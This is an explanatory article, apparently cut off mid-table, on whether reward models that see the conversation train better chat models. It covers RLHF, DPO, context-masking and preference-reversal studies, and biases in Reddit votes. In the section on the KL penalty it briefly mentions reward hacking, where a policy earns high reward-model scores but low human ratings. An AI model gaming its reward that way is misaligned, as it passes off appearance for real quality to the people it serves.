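# Do reward models that see the conversation train better chat models than reward models that judge only the reply?

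## What a reward model scores, and what counts as conversational context

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's reply. Developers train it on preferences, usually people's and sometimes another AI system's, and then train a chat model to produce replies that score highly. The chat model's behavior therefore depends a good deal on what the scores reflect, and it is an open question how much of the conversation the reward model needs as input.

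If someone writes in an office group chat that Tom, the manager, has booked a month in Bali, "Dibs on his parking space" is a decent joke. The same reply would be appalling if the news were that Tom died last night. This difference is a matter of pragmatics, the study of how meaning and appropriateness depend on situation, speaker and audience as well as the literal words. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), the experiment closest to the question of which context a reward model should have, describes the skill of judging such differences as an ability to "read the room". Humour, implied meaning, tact and emotional support all require this skill, and tasks that involve them are pragmatic tasks.

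### From preferences to a trained chat model

The usual way to train a chat model with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors also ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋.

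The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, r(x, y). To fit it, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. If the two replies have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both replies answer the same prompt.

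A reward model's single score simplifies human preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on RLHF, lists reasons to distrust the score: preferences change over time, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

In the last stage the chat model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy, writes replies to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small, clipped steps so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is

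average of r(x, y) − β · KL( policy ‖ starting model )

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward odd replies of a kind the reward model was never trained on, for which its scores are meaningless. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, also uses the penalty to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

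This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of y) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce two replies, and one scores a point higher than the other. The optimal policy produces the higher-scored reply 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and 7.4 times as often when β = 0.5. A one-point error in the score changes this ratio by the same factor.

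Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above so that the Bradley–Terry loss applies directly to the policy. A reply's score is replaced by β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Training then amounts to classification on preference pairs, and the policy doesn't need to generate replies during it.

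### Four inputs and two meanings of "content-only"

The x in these formulas can include very different amounts of conversation. Suppose the last message before the joke in Tom's case is "So he won't be in on Monday", which could follow either piece of news.

| Input to the reward model | What it adds in the office example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | The parking-space joke | Any sign of what the joke answers |
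| Reply and last message | Tom's absence on Monday | The reason for it |
| Reply and full thread | Bali, or the death | Who is in the group, and what they find funny |
| Reply, full thread and metadata | The group's name and the time of posting | Whatever nobody wrote down |

A response-only reward model receives only the reply. A conversation-conditioned model also receives the messages the reply answers, whether the last one or all of them, and a metadata-conditioned model receives facts about the setting as well. Metadata can change how a reply should be scored. A group of old friends called "Gallows Humour" might forgive a joke on the day of a funeral, and the thread alone might not reveal that. On a forum, the thread can also include rival replies to the same post, which a chat assistant does not normally have.

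In the strict sense, a "content-only" reward model receives only the reply. The term is also used more loosely for a model whose score is supposed to measure qualities such as correctness or helpfulness, but not social fit. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model of this looser kind, which takes a query and two replies, writes out its reasoning, and picks a winner on instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) uses a narrower target, with each reply labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Both designs give the reward model the prompt. Conversely, someone could train a reward model on upvotes but show it only the reply, so that it has a social target without any information about the situation.

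To test whether seeing the conversation helps, an experiment has to keep the reward model's training target fixed. If a reward model trained on votes with the full thread produces a more tactful chat model than one trained on correctness labels, the votes may explain the whole difference. Different targets can overlap. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's outputs also marked whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and a rating of "helpful" presumably includes some allowance for tone.

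Few reward models in practice see only the reply. InstructGPT's reward model took the prompt and the reply. Llama 2's also took the earlier turns, and Meta's own preference data averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a reward model as one that evaluates an output given an input. So for most systems, the practical question is whether the reward model uses the conversation it receives at all.

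A reward model that sees the prompt need not use it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a preference dataset typically pairs each prompt with its own two replies, which appear nowhere else. The loss falls whenever the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's, and a model can achieve this from features of the replies alone. They found signs of this in published reward models that score well on benchmarks.

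### Situation, reply and fit

It helps to split the score into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the situation, b(y) only on the reply, and c(x, y) is the part for the fit between them. Some invented numbers for the two versions of Tom's story, with the joke and a message of condolence as the candidate replies:

| Conversation | Reply | a: situation | b: reply | c: fit | Score |
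|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is off to Bali | Joke | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Tom is off to Bali | Condolence | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Tom has died | Joke | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tom has died | Condolence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Within a conversation, a(x) adds the same amount to both replies' scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The joke leads the condolence by 5 points under the holiday news and trails it by 3 under the news of Tom's death. The reply part favours the joke by 1 point in both cases, while the fit part, c(x, y), favours the joke by 4 points in the first case and the condolence by 4 in the second. Only the fit part can reverse the order of two replies when the conversation changes. Without it, the joke would lead by 1 point in every conversation, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a 73% chance of beating the condolence, even after the news of Tom's death.

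Rafailov and colleagues prove the general version of the cancellation. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt x imply the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because the extra term multiplies the weight of every reply to that prompt by the same factor. This result applies to the optimum, and two finite PPO runs may still turn out differently. Still, a reward model that has learned only a(x) gives a policy no information about which reply to choose.

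Pairwise training leaves a(x) free to take any value, but it turns out to have some structure. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 replies per prompt from each of five chat models, averaged the scores, and tried to predict the average from the prompt alone with a linear model. For one reward model, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on the chat model. The averages also reflect the quality and fit of each chat model's typical replies, so they do not measure a(x) cleanly, but they suggest that raw scores from different conversations carry information about the conversations themselves.

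The situation part, a(x), can matter more when the training data consists of single replies, each marked "rewarded" or "not rewarded", instead of pairs. The reward model can then lower its loss directly by learning that some conversations attract more rewarded replies than others. The KARMA reward models were trained on labels of this kind. Metadata can affect a(x), and it can also affect the fit part, as the name of the gallows-humour group would.

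Separating b from c requires a convention, because adding a point to the joke's b and taking a point off each of its c's changes no score. Mao and colleagues, who call the two parts the prompt-free and the prompt-related reward, use a balancing rule. For a given pair of replies, they choose an amount to subtract from the total gap so that σ of the remainder, averaged over the prompts that could have produced the pair, equals one half. The prompt-related part then favours neither reply until one knows the prompt. In Tom's case, with both conversations equally likely, the amount is 1 point, as in the table. If four conversations in five were about holidays, it would be about 4.5. The apparent intrinsic quality of a reply therefore depends partly on which conversations the dataset contains.

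A response-only reward model can also go somewhat beyond b(y), in the everyday sense, because a reply can reveal its context. For example, "I'm so sorry for your loss" strongly suggests that someone has died. The model can sometimes guess the situation from the reply and score accordingly, but it cannot detect when the condolence answers a message about Bali.

### Accuracy before training, behaviour after it

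Offline accuracy is how well a reward model predicts held-out preferences before anyone uses it for training. Researchers compute it in two ways. Within-prompt accuracy is the share of reply pairs to the same prompt that the reward model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define and analyse this version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Pooled accuracy mixes replies from different conversations and measures how often the model classifies them correctly. A common pooled measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen rewarded reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unrewarded one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

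A reward model that scores only the situation, not the reply, can still do well on metrics pooled across prompts. Suppose readers reward three of four replies in the Bali thread and one of four in the thread about the death, and a model scores every reply in the Bali thread 3 and every reply in the other thread 0. With a cut-off between those scores, it classifies six of the eight replies correctly. Of the 16 possible pairings of a rewarded with an unrewarded reply, it orders nine correctly, ties on six and gets one wrong, for an AUC of 0.75. Its within-prompt performance is no better than chance, because it gives all replies to the same message the same score.

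Within-prompt accuracy is not affected by a(x), but a high score does not prove that the model uses the conversation. If a joke is a better reply than condolences in 80 conversations out of 100, a response-only model that always scores the joke higher reaches 80%, and its errors fall on the 20 conversations where tact matters most. An accuracy of 100% is not a sensible target on real data either, because labellers disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

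Downstream performance is how the policy behaves after training on the reward model's scores. It can be measured by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people, or a language model acting as judge, prefer one model's reply to another's. For example, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Benchmarks for humour, toxicity or truthfulness measure narrower aspects of behaviour. In 2023 the *Llama 2* report treated reward-model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final chat model's performance, and expected improvements in accuracy to carry over directly to the chat model, everything else being equal. Everything else may not be equal, because within-prompt accuracy depends only on which of two replies scores higher, while the policy's training also depends on the size of the difference.

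## Tests of how much reward models use the conversation

A direct way to test whether a reward model uses the conversation is to delete part of it and measure how far accuracy falls. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in the Context* with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 pairs of replies covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They then removed increasing amounts of context from the beginning of held-out conversations. The model ranked 72.0% of pairs correctly with the full context, 71.9% with half of the context tokens removed, 68.5% with 90% removed, and 61.8% with 97% removed.

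The model was 72% accurate with the full conversation and 68.5% accurate with a tenth of it, while guessing would give 50%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model scores mostly from the reply and has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't the quality one wants to reward.

The model does seem to use the last message but get little from earlier ones. Going from the last 10% of tokens to the last 3% causes a drop of 6.6 points, nearly twice the drop from removing the first 90%. In a 300-token conversation, this means going from the last 30 tokens to the last nine, or roughly from a user's closing question to a fragment of it.

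The earlier parts of the conversations may have contained little that the reward model needed. Dou and colleagues took conversations with more than 300 tokens of context, divided each into ten equal segments, and asked GPT-4o whether each segment was relevant to judging the replies. It found relevant segments throughout, but they tended to be near the end. Even a perfect judge might therefore lose little from the same cuts on this dataset, so the flat part of the curve reflects HH-RLHF as well as the reward model. In the office example, the cut would matter because it would remove the news about Tom and leave "So he won't be in on Monday."

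The experiment also doesn't measure how well a response-only reward model would do. The paper gives no accuracy for replies with all context removed. The model had also trained on complete conversations, so heavily cut ones were unfamiliar input. A model trained only on replies could learn to make better use of the clues in them, and might well beat 61.8%.

Dou and colleagues' other evidence is attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes its state at a given position. Their heat map shows less neglect of the conversation than their summary suggests. Two marker tokens, one at the start of the input and one between the conversation and the reply, receive 60% to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The conversation receives 5% to 22% and the reply 6% to 20%. The conversation's share is at least as large as the reply's in six of the seven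 groups of layers, which fits poorly with the idea that the reply dominates.

Researchers dispute how far attention weights show what a model's output depends on. For example, the model's internal state at the marker between conversation and reply can already contain information about everything before it, so attention to the marker may be indirect attention to the conversation. The masking result is better evidence because that test changes the input and measures the effect on the rankings.

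### Training a reward model to attend to the context

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. First a language model marks the segments of each conversation that are relevant to judging the replies, in the same way as above. The reward model then minimises

Bradley–Terry loss − (β/2)(Z₊ + Z₋) + (γ/2)(J₊ + J₋)

Z is the average attention score of the relevant tokens, and J measures how unevenly the attention falls on them. The subscripts stand for the preferred and the rejected reply. The first added term rewards attention to the relevant parts. The second discourages uneven attention, because a model can raise the average by putting very high attention on a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training set. Dou and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

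After training on HH-RLHF, the standard reward model averaged 58.80% accuracy on four preference datasets from other sources, and AttnRM averaged 60.74%, with gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points on each dataset. The improvement is small, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and does nothing specific to context, achieved some of it, reaching 60.05%.

The more interesting test is what happens to a chat model. Dou and colleagues used PPO to train policies on the different reward models, and GPT-4o compared their replies to 100 prompts per task. The figures are wins, ties and losses for the AttnRM policy, with a column for each opponent's reward model:

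| Task | Standard | Standard, with KL penalty | WARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36 / 44 / 20 | 31 / 46 / 23 | 29 / 53 / 18 |
| Helpfulness | 38 / 40 / 22 | 32 / 45 / 23 | 24 / 58 / 18 |
| Summaries | 62 / 9 / 29 | 59 / 14 / 27 | 47 / 11 / 42 |

A hundred prompts is a small sample. Excluding ties, the two dialogue results against the standard reward model are about two standard errors from an even split, and the summary result is about three and a half. The standard reward model also appears to lack the KL penalty, since the paper lists a version with it separately. Against that version, the dialogue results are little more than one standard error from an even split, but the lead on summaries remains. Against WARM, all three results are less than two standard errors from an even split.

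So most of the effect comes from the summaries. It makes sense that the effect is largest there, because nobody can judge a summary without the post it summarises. A reward model that makes little use of the post should do worst on this task, so using the post should help most here.

Dou and colleagues tested AttnRM with one component left out at a time, which gives some idea of where the improvement comes from. On HH-RLHF prompts, the full AttnRM policy beat the standard one in 63.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. Its win rate was 57.5% without the marking of relevant segments, and 62.6% when Llama 3.1 8B did the marking instead of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't depend much on GPT-4o being both marker and judge. Marking mattered less on prompts from other datasets, where the win rate was 62.8% without it, 62.8% with Llama's marking and 65.1% with GPT-4o's. At least on familiar prompts, directing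 attention to the right passages seems to help more than increasing attention to the whole conversation.

This is some evidence that better use of context improves the trained model. But both reward models in the comparison receive the entire conversation, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of removing it. Also, none of the three tasks tests pragmatics, and a policy could get better at summarising Reddit posts without getting better at judging when to joke.

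### Tests in which the better reply changes

Dou and colleagues also edited conversations by hand to make a reply unsuitable. In one, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips, and the reply recommends meal prepping and a variety of whole foods. They changed the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, and kept the reply the same. The standard reward model's score for the reply fell only from 3.06 to 2.91, while AttnRM's fell from 2.89 to 1.57.

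These cases are hard to interpret because they compare one reply's score across conversations, and the situation part of the score can differ between conversations. A cleaner test scores two replies in each of two contexts and checks whether their ranking reverses when it should.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) on this principle. In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply focuses on nutrition and history, the other on the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better if the student is writing for a nutrition class, and the second if the essay is for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated more than 20,000 such samples, and in a small check people agreed with its labels at least 95% of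 the time. Each context is paired with another that reverses the preference, so a reward model that ignores the context gets exactly half of the comparisons right.

The context comes in two forms. A criterion states outright what to look for, such as a formal and technical tone. A scenario only describes the circumstances, and leaves the reward model to work out what they call for. Pitis and colleagues tested ordinary reward models, GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge (a language model that rates replies on instruction), and a Mistral reward model that they fine-tuned on RPR. Accuracy in per cent:

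| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

Ordinary reward models can use context, at least when it is short and next to the question. Their scores drop 10 to 15 points when the context describes a scenario instead of stating the criterion. That drop is more relevant to conversations, where the model has to infer the criterion. Fine-tuning nearly closes the gap on test questions of the same kind as the training data. On a separate benchmark that uses system prompts as context, fine-tuning raised the Mistral model's score from 67.9% to 78.7%.

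Reward models find it much harder to use context that contradicts the usual idea of quality. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies, and added an instruction to give poor replies the higher ratings. UltraRM agreed with the voters 77.1% of the time without any context, and still agreed with them 71.9% of the time with the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. No chat user would send such an instruction, but the result shows how little an explicit sentence in the input can affect a reward model's ratings.

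The paper also gives a bound that separates two ways of going wrong. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. If c is the true context and ĉ the one the reward model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term is the error the model would make if it had the true context. The second is the error caused by assuming the wrong context. Suppose a reward model has learned the scores for both versions of Tom's story perfectly, but sees only the message about Monday and assumes he is in Bali. It should score the condolence 3 points above the joke, but it scores the joke 5 points higher. The second term accounts for the whole 8-point error. Showing the model the earlier message would fix this, but more training on preferences wouldn't.

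Pitis and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena illustrate the same distinction. Their fine-tuned model agreed with the voters 77.2% of the time without context, and 78.1% of the time when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the voter had preferred and wrote the context to fit, agreement rose to 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because such a context can reveal the voter's choice. The small gain from guessed contexts suggests that elaborating on a prompt adds little without new information about the person or the occasion.

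Information about the user can make a reward model much more accurate. Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies as each of them would. Their fine-tuned model matched 52.8% of the choices without a profile and 80.3% with it. It matched 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from two of the user's earlier choices, and 76.2% with one inferred from 32. GPT-4 Turbo probably applied the users' tastes more consistently than a person would, so the gain with real users may be smaller.

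Reward models vary widely on such tests. Dou and colleagues tested their standard model, trained only on HH-RLHF, on RPR, and in 81% of cases it still ranked the same reply first when the scenario changed. If it reversed the order correctly in the other 19%, it got about 60% of the individual comparisons right. UltraRM's 77% to 88% is far better, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

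GPT-4 Turbo wrote the RPR contexts, so the criteria in them may be unusually tidy. For *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria instead. They compared pairs of replies and marked which was better under each criterion, or whether the two tied. After the team discarded vague criteria and disputed labels, 3,725 comparisons remained, 417 of them between text replies to text prompts. The rest involve images, video, audio or 3D objects. One text prompt is a question about how to find a neighbour's wifi password, and the criterion is that the reply should strongly discourage unethical behaviour.

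Jin and colleagues first asked each LLM judge for its preference without a criterion, then split the comparisons by whether that preference matched the human label. When the judges were given the criterion, accuracy was lower on the comparisons where their initial preference conflicted with the label, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, since a judge is more likely to start out wrong on a hard comparison. But it fits the Chatbot Arena result, since both judges follow the context less reliably when it goes against their initial preference.

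Training data makes a large difference here too. Jin and colleagues trained one reward model on general preference pairs plus 69,000 pairs with a written criterion, and another on the general pairs alone. On text comparisons without ties, the first reached 85.8% and the second 62.3%. The untrained base model, prompted as a judge, reached 74.0%. Taken at face value, these results show that ordinary preference training made the model worse at applying a stated criterion, but the comparison is rough because the base model writes a verdict while the trained models produce a score.

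In both of these datasets, the context is an extra sentence or paragraph attached to the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts it in the user's request instead. For each of the benchmark's 1,097 items, language models wrote four replies to one prompt in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new versions of the prompt, each of which makes one of the replies the most suitable. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal reply suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, chatty one suits a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

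Every reply is the right answer to one of the four prompts and a wrong answer to the other three. A response-only reward model would therefore get 50% of pairwise comparisons right and choose the best of the four replies 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 69.97% of the pairs right. It picked the best reply 49.16% of the time, just below the top result of 49.27%, from a model with 235 billion parameters. These models use the request, but they miss the most suitable reply about half the time, even when the request is written to single it out.

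Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. Skywork ranked the four replies identically across all three wordings in 57.95% of cases, while the 235-billion-parameter model, which writes out a complete ranking, did so in 16.34%. A policy in training meets many phrasings of the same request, so a reward model this sensitive to wording would give it a noisy signal. Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model good, however, since a response-only model would score 100%.

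RMGAP comes closer to pragmatics than the other tests because it tests whether the manner of a reply suits its audience and purpose. But language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, all in English, and the prompts state their audience more explicitly than people usually do. Neither Zhou and Li nor Pitis and colleagues trained a policy on any of these rewards.

Using an LLM judge as the reward in PPO is harder because PPO needs a score for each reply, and Jin and colleagues found that judges apply criteria much better when they see both replies together. GPT-4o-mini was right in 69.2% of comparisons when it saw the replies side by side and 51.0% when it scored them one at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 71.6% to 53.3%. Zhou and Li found a similar drop with Qwen2.5-7B, which got 58.2% of pairs right when it ranked all four replies together and 43.8% when it scored each separately.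 The second figure is probably below 50% because their measure counts tied scores as errors. A judge can therefore appear sensitive to context in a benchmark that compares replies, but lose much of that sensitivity when it scores them separately, as PPO requires.

### Separating the reply's own appeal from its fit

If ordinary training lets a reward model succeed on features of the replies, one response is to measure how much those features contribute and train the model to rely on them less. Mao and colleagues, who split the reward into the prompt-free and prompt-related parts described earlier, compute the prompt-free part during training, without an additional model. They use the difference in prompt-free reward between two replies to decide which training pairs to prioritise.

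Tom's story shows why the gap is informative. The reply part of the score favours the joke by 1 point. When Tom is in Bali, that order is already right, and the reward model can lower its loss just by raising the joke's reply score. When Tom has died, that order is wrong, and raising the joke's reply score raises the loss. To get both pairs right, the model has to learn something about how the reply fits the conversation. In toy examples that Mao and colleagues constructed, the prompt-free gap captured the reward model's bias towards features of the replies, and the prompt-related gap captured the preferences that generalise.

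*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a small decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the reply, and uses the decoder's error to regularise the reward model. The idea is that a reply that answers the prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct that intent. Training the decoder takes less than an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

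It's doubtful that this would help much with tact, because a cruel remark about Tom's death can reveal the topic of the conversation as clearly as a kind one. The paper also tests how sensitive the decoder is to what it calls stylistic artifacts, using replies that GPT-4o-mini rewrote in a different style while keeping the facts. Sensitivity to style is a reasonable concern for maths answers. But in RMGAP's armed-robbery example the user is asking for a particular style, so a reward model that had learned to disregard style would have no basis for choosing between the replies. Any method for removing shortcuts must assume that some features are irrelevant, and tone is seldom irrelevant in socially sensitive conversation.

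### Context in sound

Written conversations omit some context, such as tone of voice. "No, I'm fine" can reassure or reproach depending on the tone, but a reward model that reads a transcript receives the same words in both cases. A reward model for spoken conversation would need to judge from the audio.

Results on Jin and colleagues' benchmark suggest that reward models handle audio less well than text. In one task, the models compare written answers to a question about a recording of roughly ten seconds. The audio version of GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in 71.0% of comparisons without ties, against 86.9% for GPT-4o on the text task. Jin and colleagues' own reward model, which was trained without audio tasks, scored 75.5% on the audio task and 85.8% on the text task. When the replies were generated sound clips, GPT-4o scored 53.3%, barely better than guessing. The tasks use different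 prompts and criteria, so the medium may not explain the whole difference. The audio tasks are also quite different from conversation. For example, one question asks at what time of day a recording could have been made, which requires recognising sounds but not noticing that a speaker is upset.

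## What votes on online replies measure

Language models or small groups of annotators produced most of the context-sensitive preference data in the tests above. Votes on forum comments are a cheaper and much larger record of how people react to replies. On Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of topic communities called subreddits, readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's score, or karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Each comment answers a post or another comment, so the data contains a conversation, a reply and the reaction of people who were following the conversation. The KARMA reward models were trained on such data.

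A comment's score is roughly

number of readers × (share who vote it up − share who vote it down)

A reward model should learn what share of the people who see a comment vote it up, but the data contains only the score. A comment gets 50 points if 1,000 people see it and 5% vote it up, or if 100 people see it and 50% vote it up.

### Predicting scores from timing, structure and text

Researchers were trying to predict Reddit scores well before anyone trained chat models on them. In *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016) sorted about four million comments from the subreddits AskMen, AskWomen and Politics into eight score levels. They measured predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over the seven boundaries between levels.

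Their network first used only seven inputs, none of them text: the comment's depth in the thread, the time since the post and since the parent comment, whether the author had started the thread, and the number and arrangement of the replies that followed. With these inputs it scored 47.0 on AskMen, 51.0 on AskWomen and 50.3 on Politics. Adding the comment's text raised the scores to 48.7, 53.1 and 51.3, a gain of one to two points.

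The inputs include replies that arrived after the comment. People reply to a comment partly because of what it says, so the reply counts already reflect some of the text's effect, and we can't conclude that the words hardly matter. A reward model doesn't have these counts, because it scores a reply before anyone has answered it.

Zayats and Ostendorf (2017), in *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM*, studied the same three subreddits with a network that passes information between neighbouring comments, so it could also use the words of the rest of the thread. Average F1:

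| Input | AskWomen | AskMen | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and structure, each comment separately | 53.2 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| The same, plus the comment's own text | 52.8 | 50.7 | 47.4 |
| Own text, plus structure passed along the thread | 54.7 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Own text and earlier comments' text | 55.0 | 53.3 | 49.9 |
| Own text, earlier text and later replies' text | 56.4 | 54.8 | 50.4 |

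Only the fourth row resembles a conversation-conditioned reward model, though it still includes reply counts. The earlier text seems to add 0.3 to 1.7 points over the row above. The two models also differ in how they use the thread's structure, so the comparison is approximate.

Later replies helped the model predict the scores of jokes. One commenter in Politics parodied people who dismiss warnings, writing as a Titanic passenger who doubts the liberals' claim that the ship is going down, because "my side is 500 feet in the air". The comment reached the top score level. The model that saw only the comment and the earlier thread predicted the lowest level. The full model predicted the correct level, probably because it also saw replies calling the comment a "nice joke" and an "accurate analogy". Both models represented a comment as an average of its word vectors, which discards word order,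 so a modern language model would have a better chance of identifying the joke without the replies.

### Exposure and earlier votes

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways the number of readers distorts scores. Early comments on a message tend to collect more votes and replies than later ones, and a dull comment in a busy subreddit can outscore an interesting one in a quiet subreddit.

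An early lead also tends to grow, because Reddit ranks comments by score. At the time of Glenski and Weninger's study, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), the site showed only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often received thousands.

Earlier votes can change how people vote as well as how many people see the comment. Observational data can't separate this effect from quality, since a comment with a high score may just be good. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated the two with a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they raised or lowered the initial ratings of randomly chosen comments and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments in total, according to MIT News. Raising a comment's initial rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote it up and increased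 its final rating by 25% on average.

Lowered ratings had no clear effect on final scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The upward effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, adding one random vote to each treated item, and got nearly the opposite result for comments. An extra upvote didn't raise their average final score, while an extra downvote reduced it by 37.4%. For posts, an upvote raised the average by 11% and a downvote reduced it by 5%. These averages are sensitive to the few items that receive thousands of points. Upvoted comments did finish higher on log scores, which reduce the influence of extreme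 values, but that test excludes every comment at zero or below. The direction of herding on comments is therefore uncertain. Still, both experiments found that a small arbitrary change could shift final scores by a quarter or more, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar replies.

Votes can also be almost unrelated to content. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that no content feature it measured had more than a negligible correlation with a post's upvotes. Upvotes did correlate with the number of comments (r = 0.317), which the paper attributes to a feedback loop between visibility and votes. The voters were AI agents, so the result is weak evidence about Reddit, but it is a reason not to assume that any large set of votes measures preferences.

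### Turning scores into training labels

Comparing only replies that had similar chances of getting votes can limit these distortions. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) ranked Reddit comments posted within a limited time of one another. Gao and colleagues, at Microsoft, used the same approach on a much larger scale to train DialogRPT, a set of rankers built on GPT-2. Each training pair consists of two replies to the same message, posted no more than an hour apart, with a minimum gap between their scores. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can't be the preferred one. The vote ranker was trained on 40.7 million pairs with a loss of the Bradley–Terry form, so it is in effect a reward model that sees the conversation.

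On held-out pairs, it picked the reply with more votes 68.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for choosing by length and 57.1% for scoring each reply by the average success of its words.

The same ranker could barely distinguish replies that belonged to a conversation from those that didn't. Given a real reply and a random one from elsewhere on Reddit, it ranked the real one higher only 52.6% of the time. A version trained for that task did so 84.3% of the time. This is probably because both replies in each of the original ranker's training pairs answered the same message, so it never had to penalise an irrelevant one. Pairing replies this way removes differences in exposure between threads, but it also removes the most obviously irrelevant replies from the data.

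The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2022), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, uses a stricter rule about time. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first, so extra time on the page can't explain that comment's higher score.

Suppose someone posts on a forum that their manager has booked a month in Bali, and three comments follow. All the numbers are invented, and real data would lack the two columns about readers:

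| Comment | Posted after | Readers | Score | Score per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
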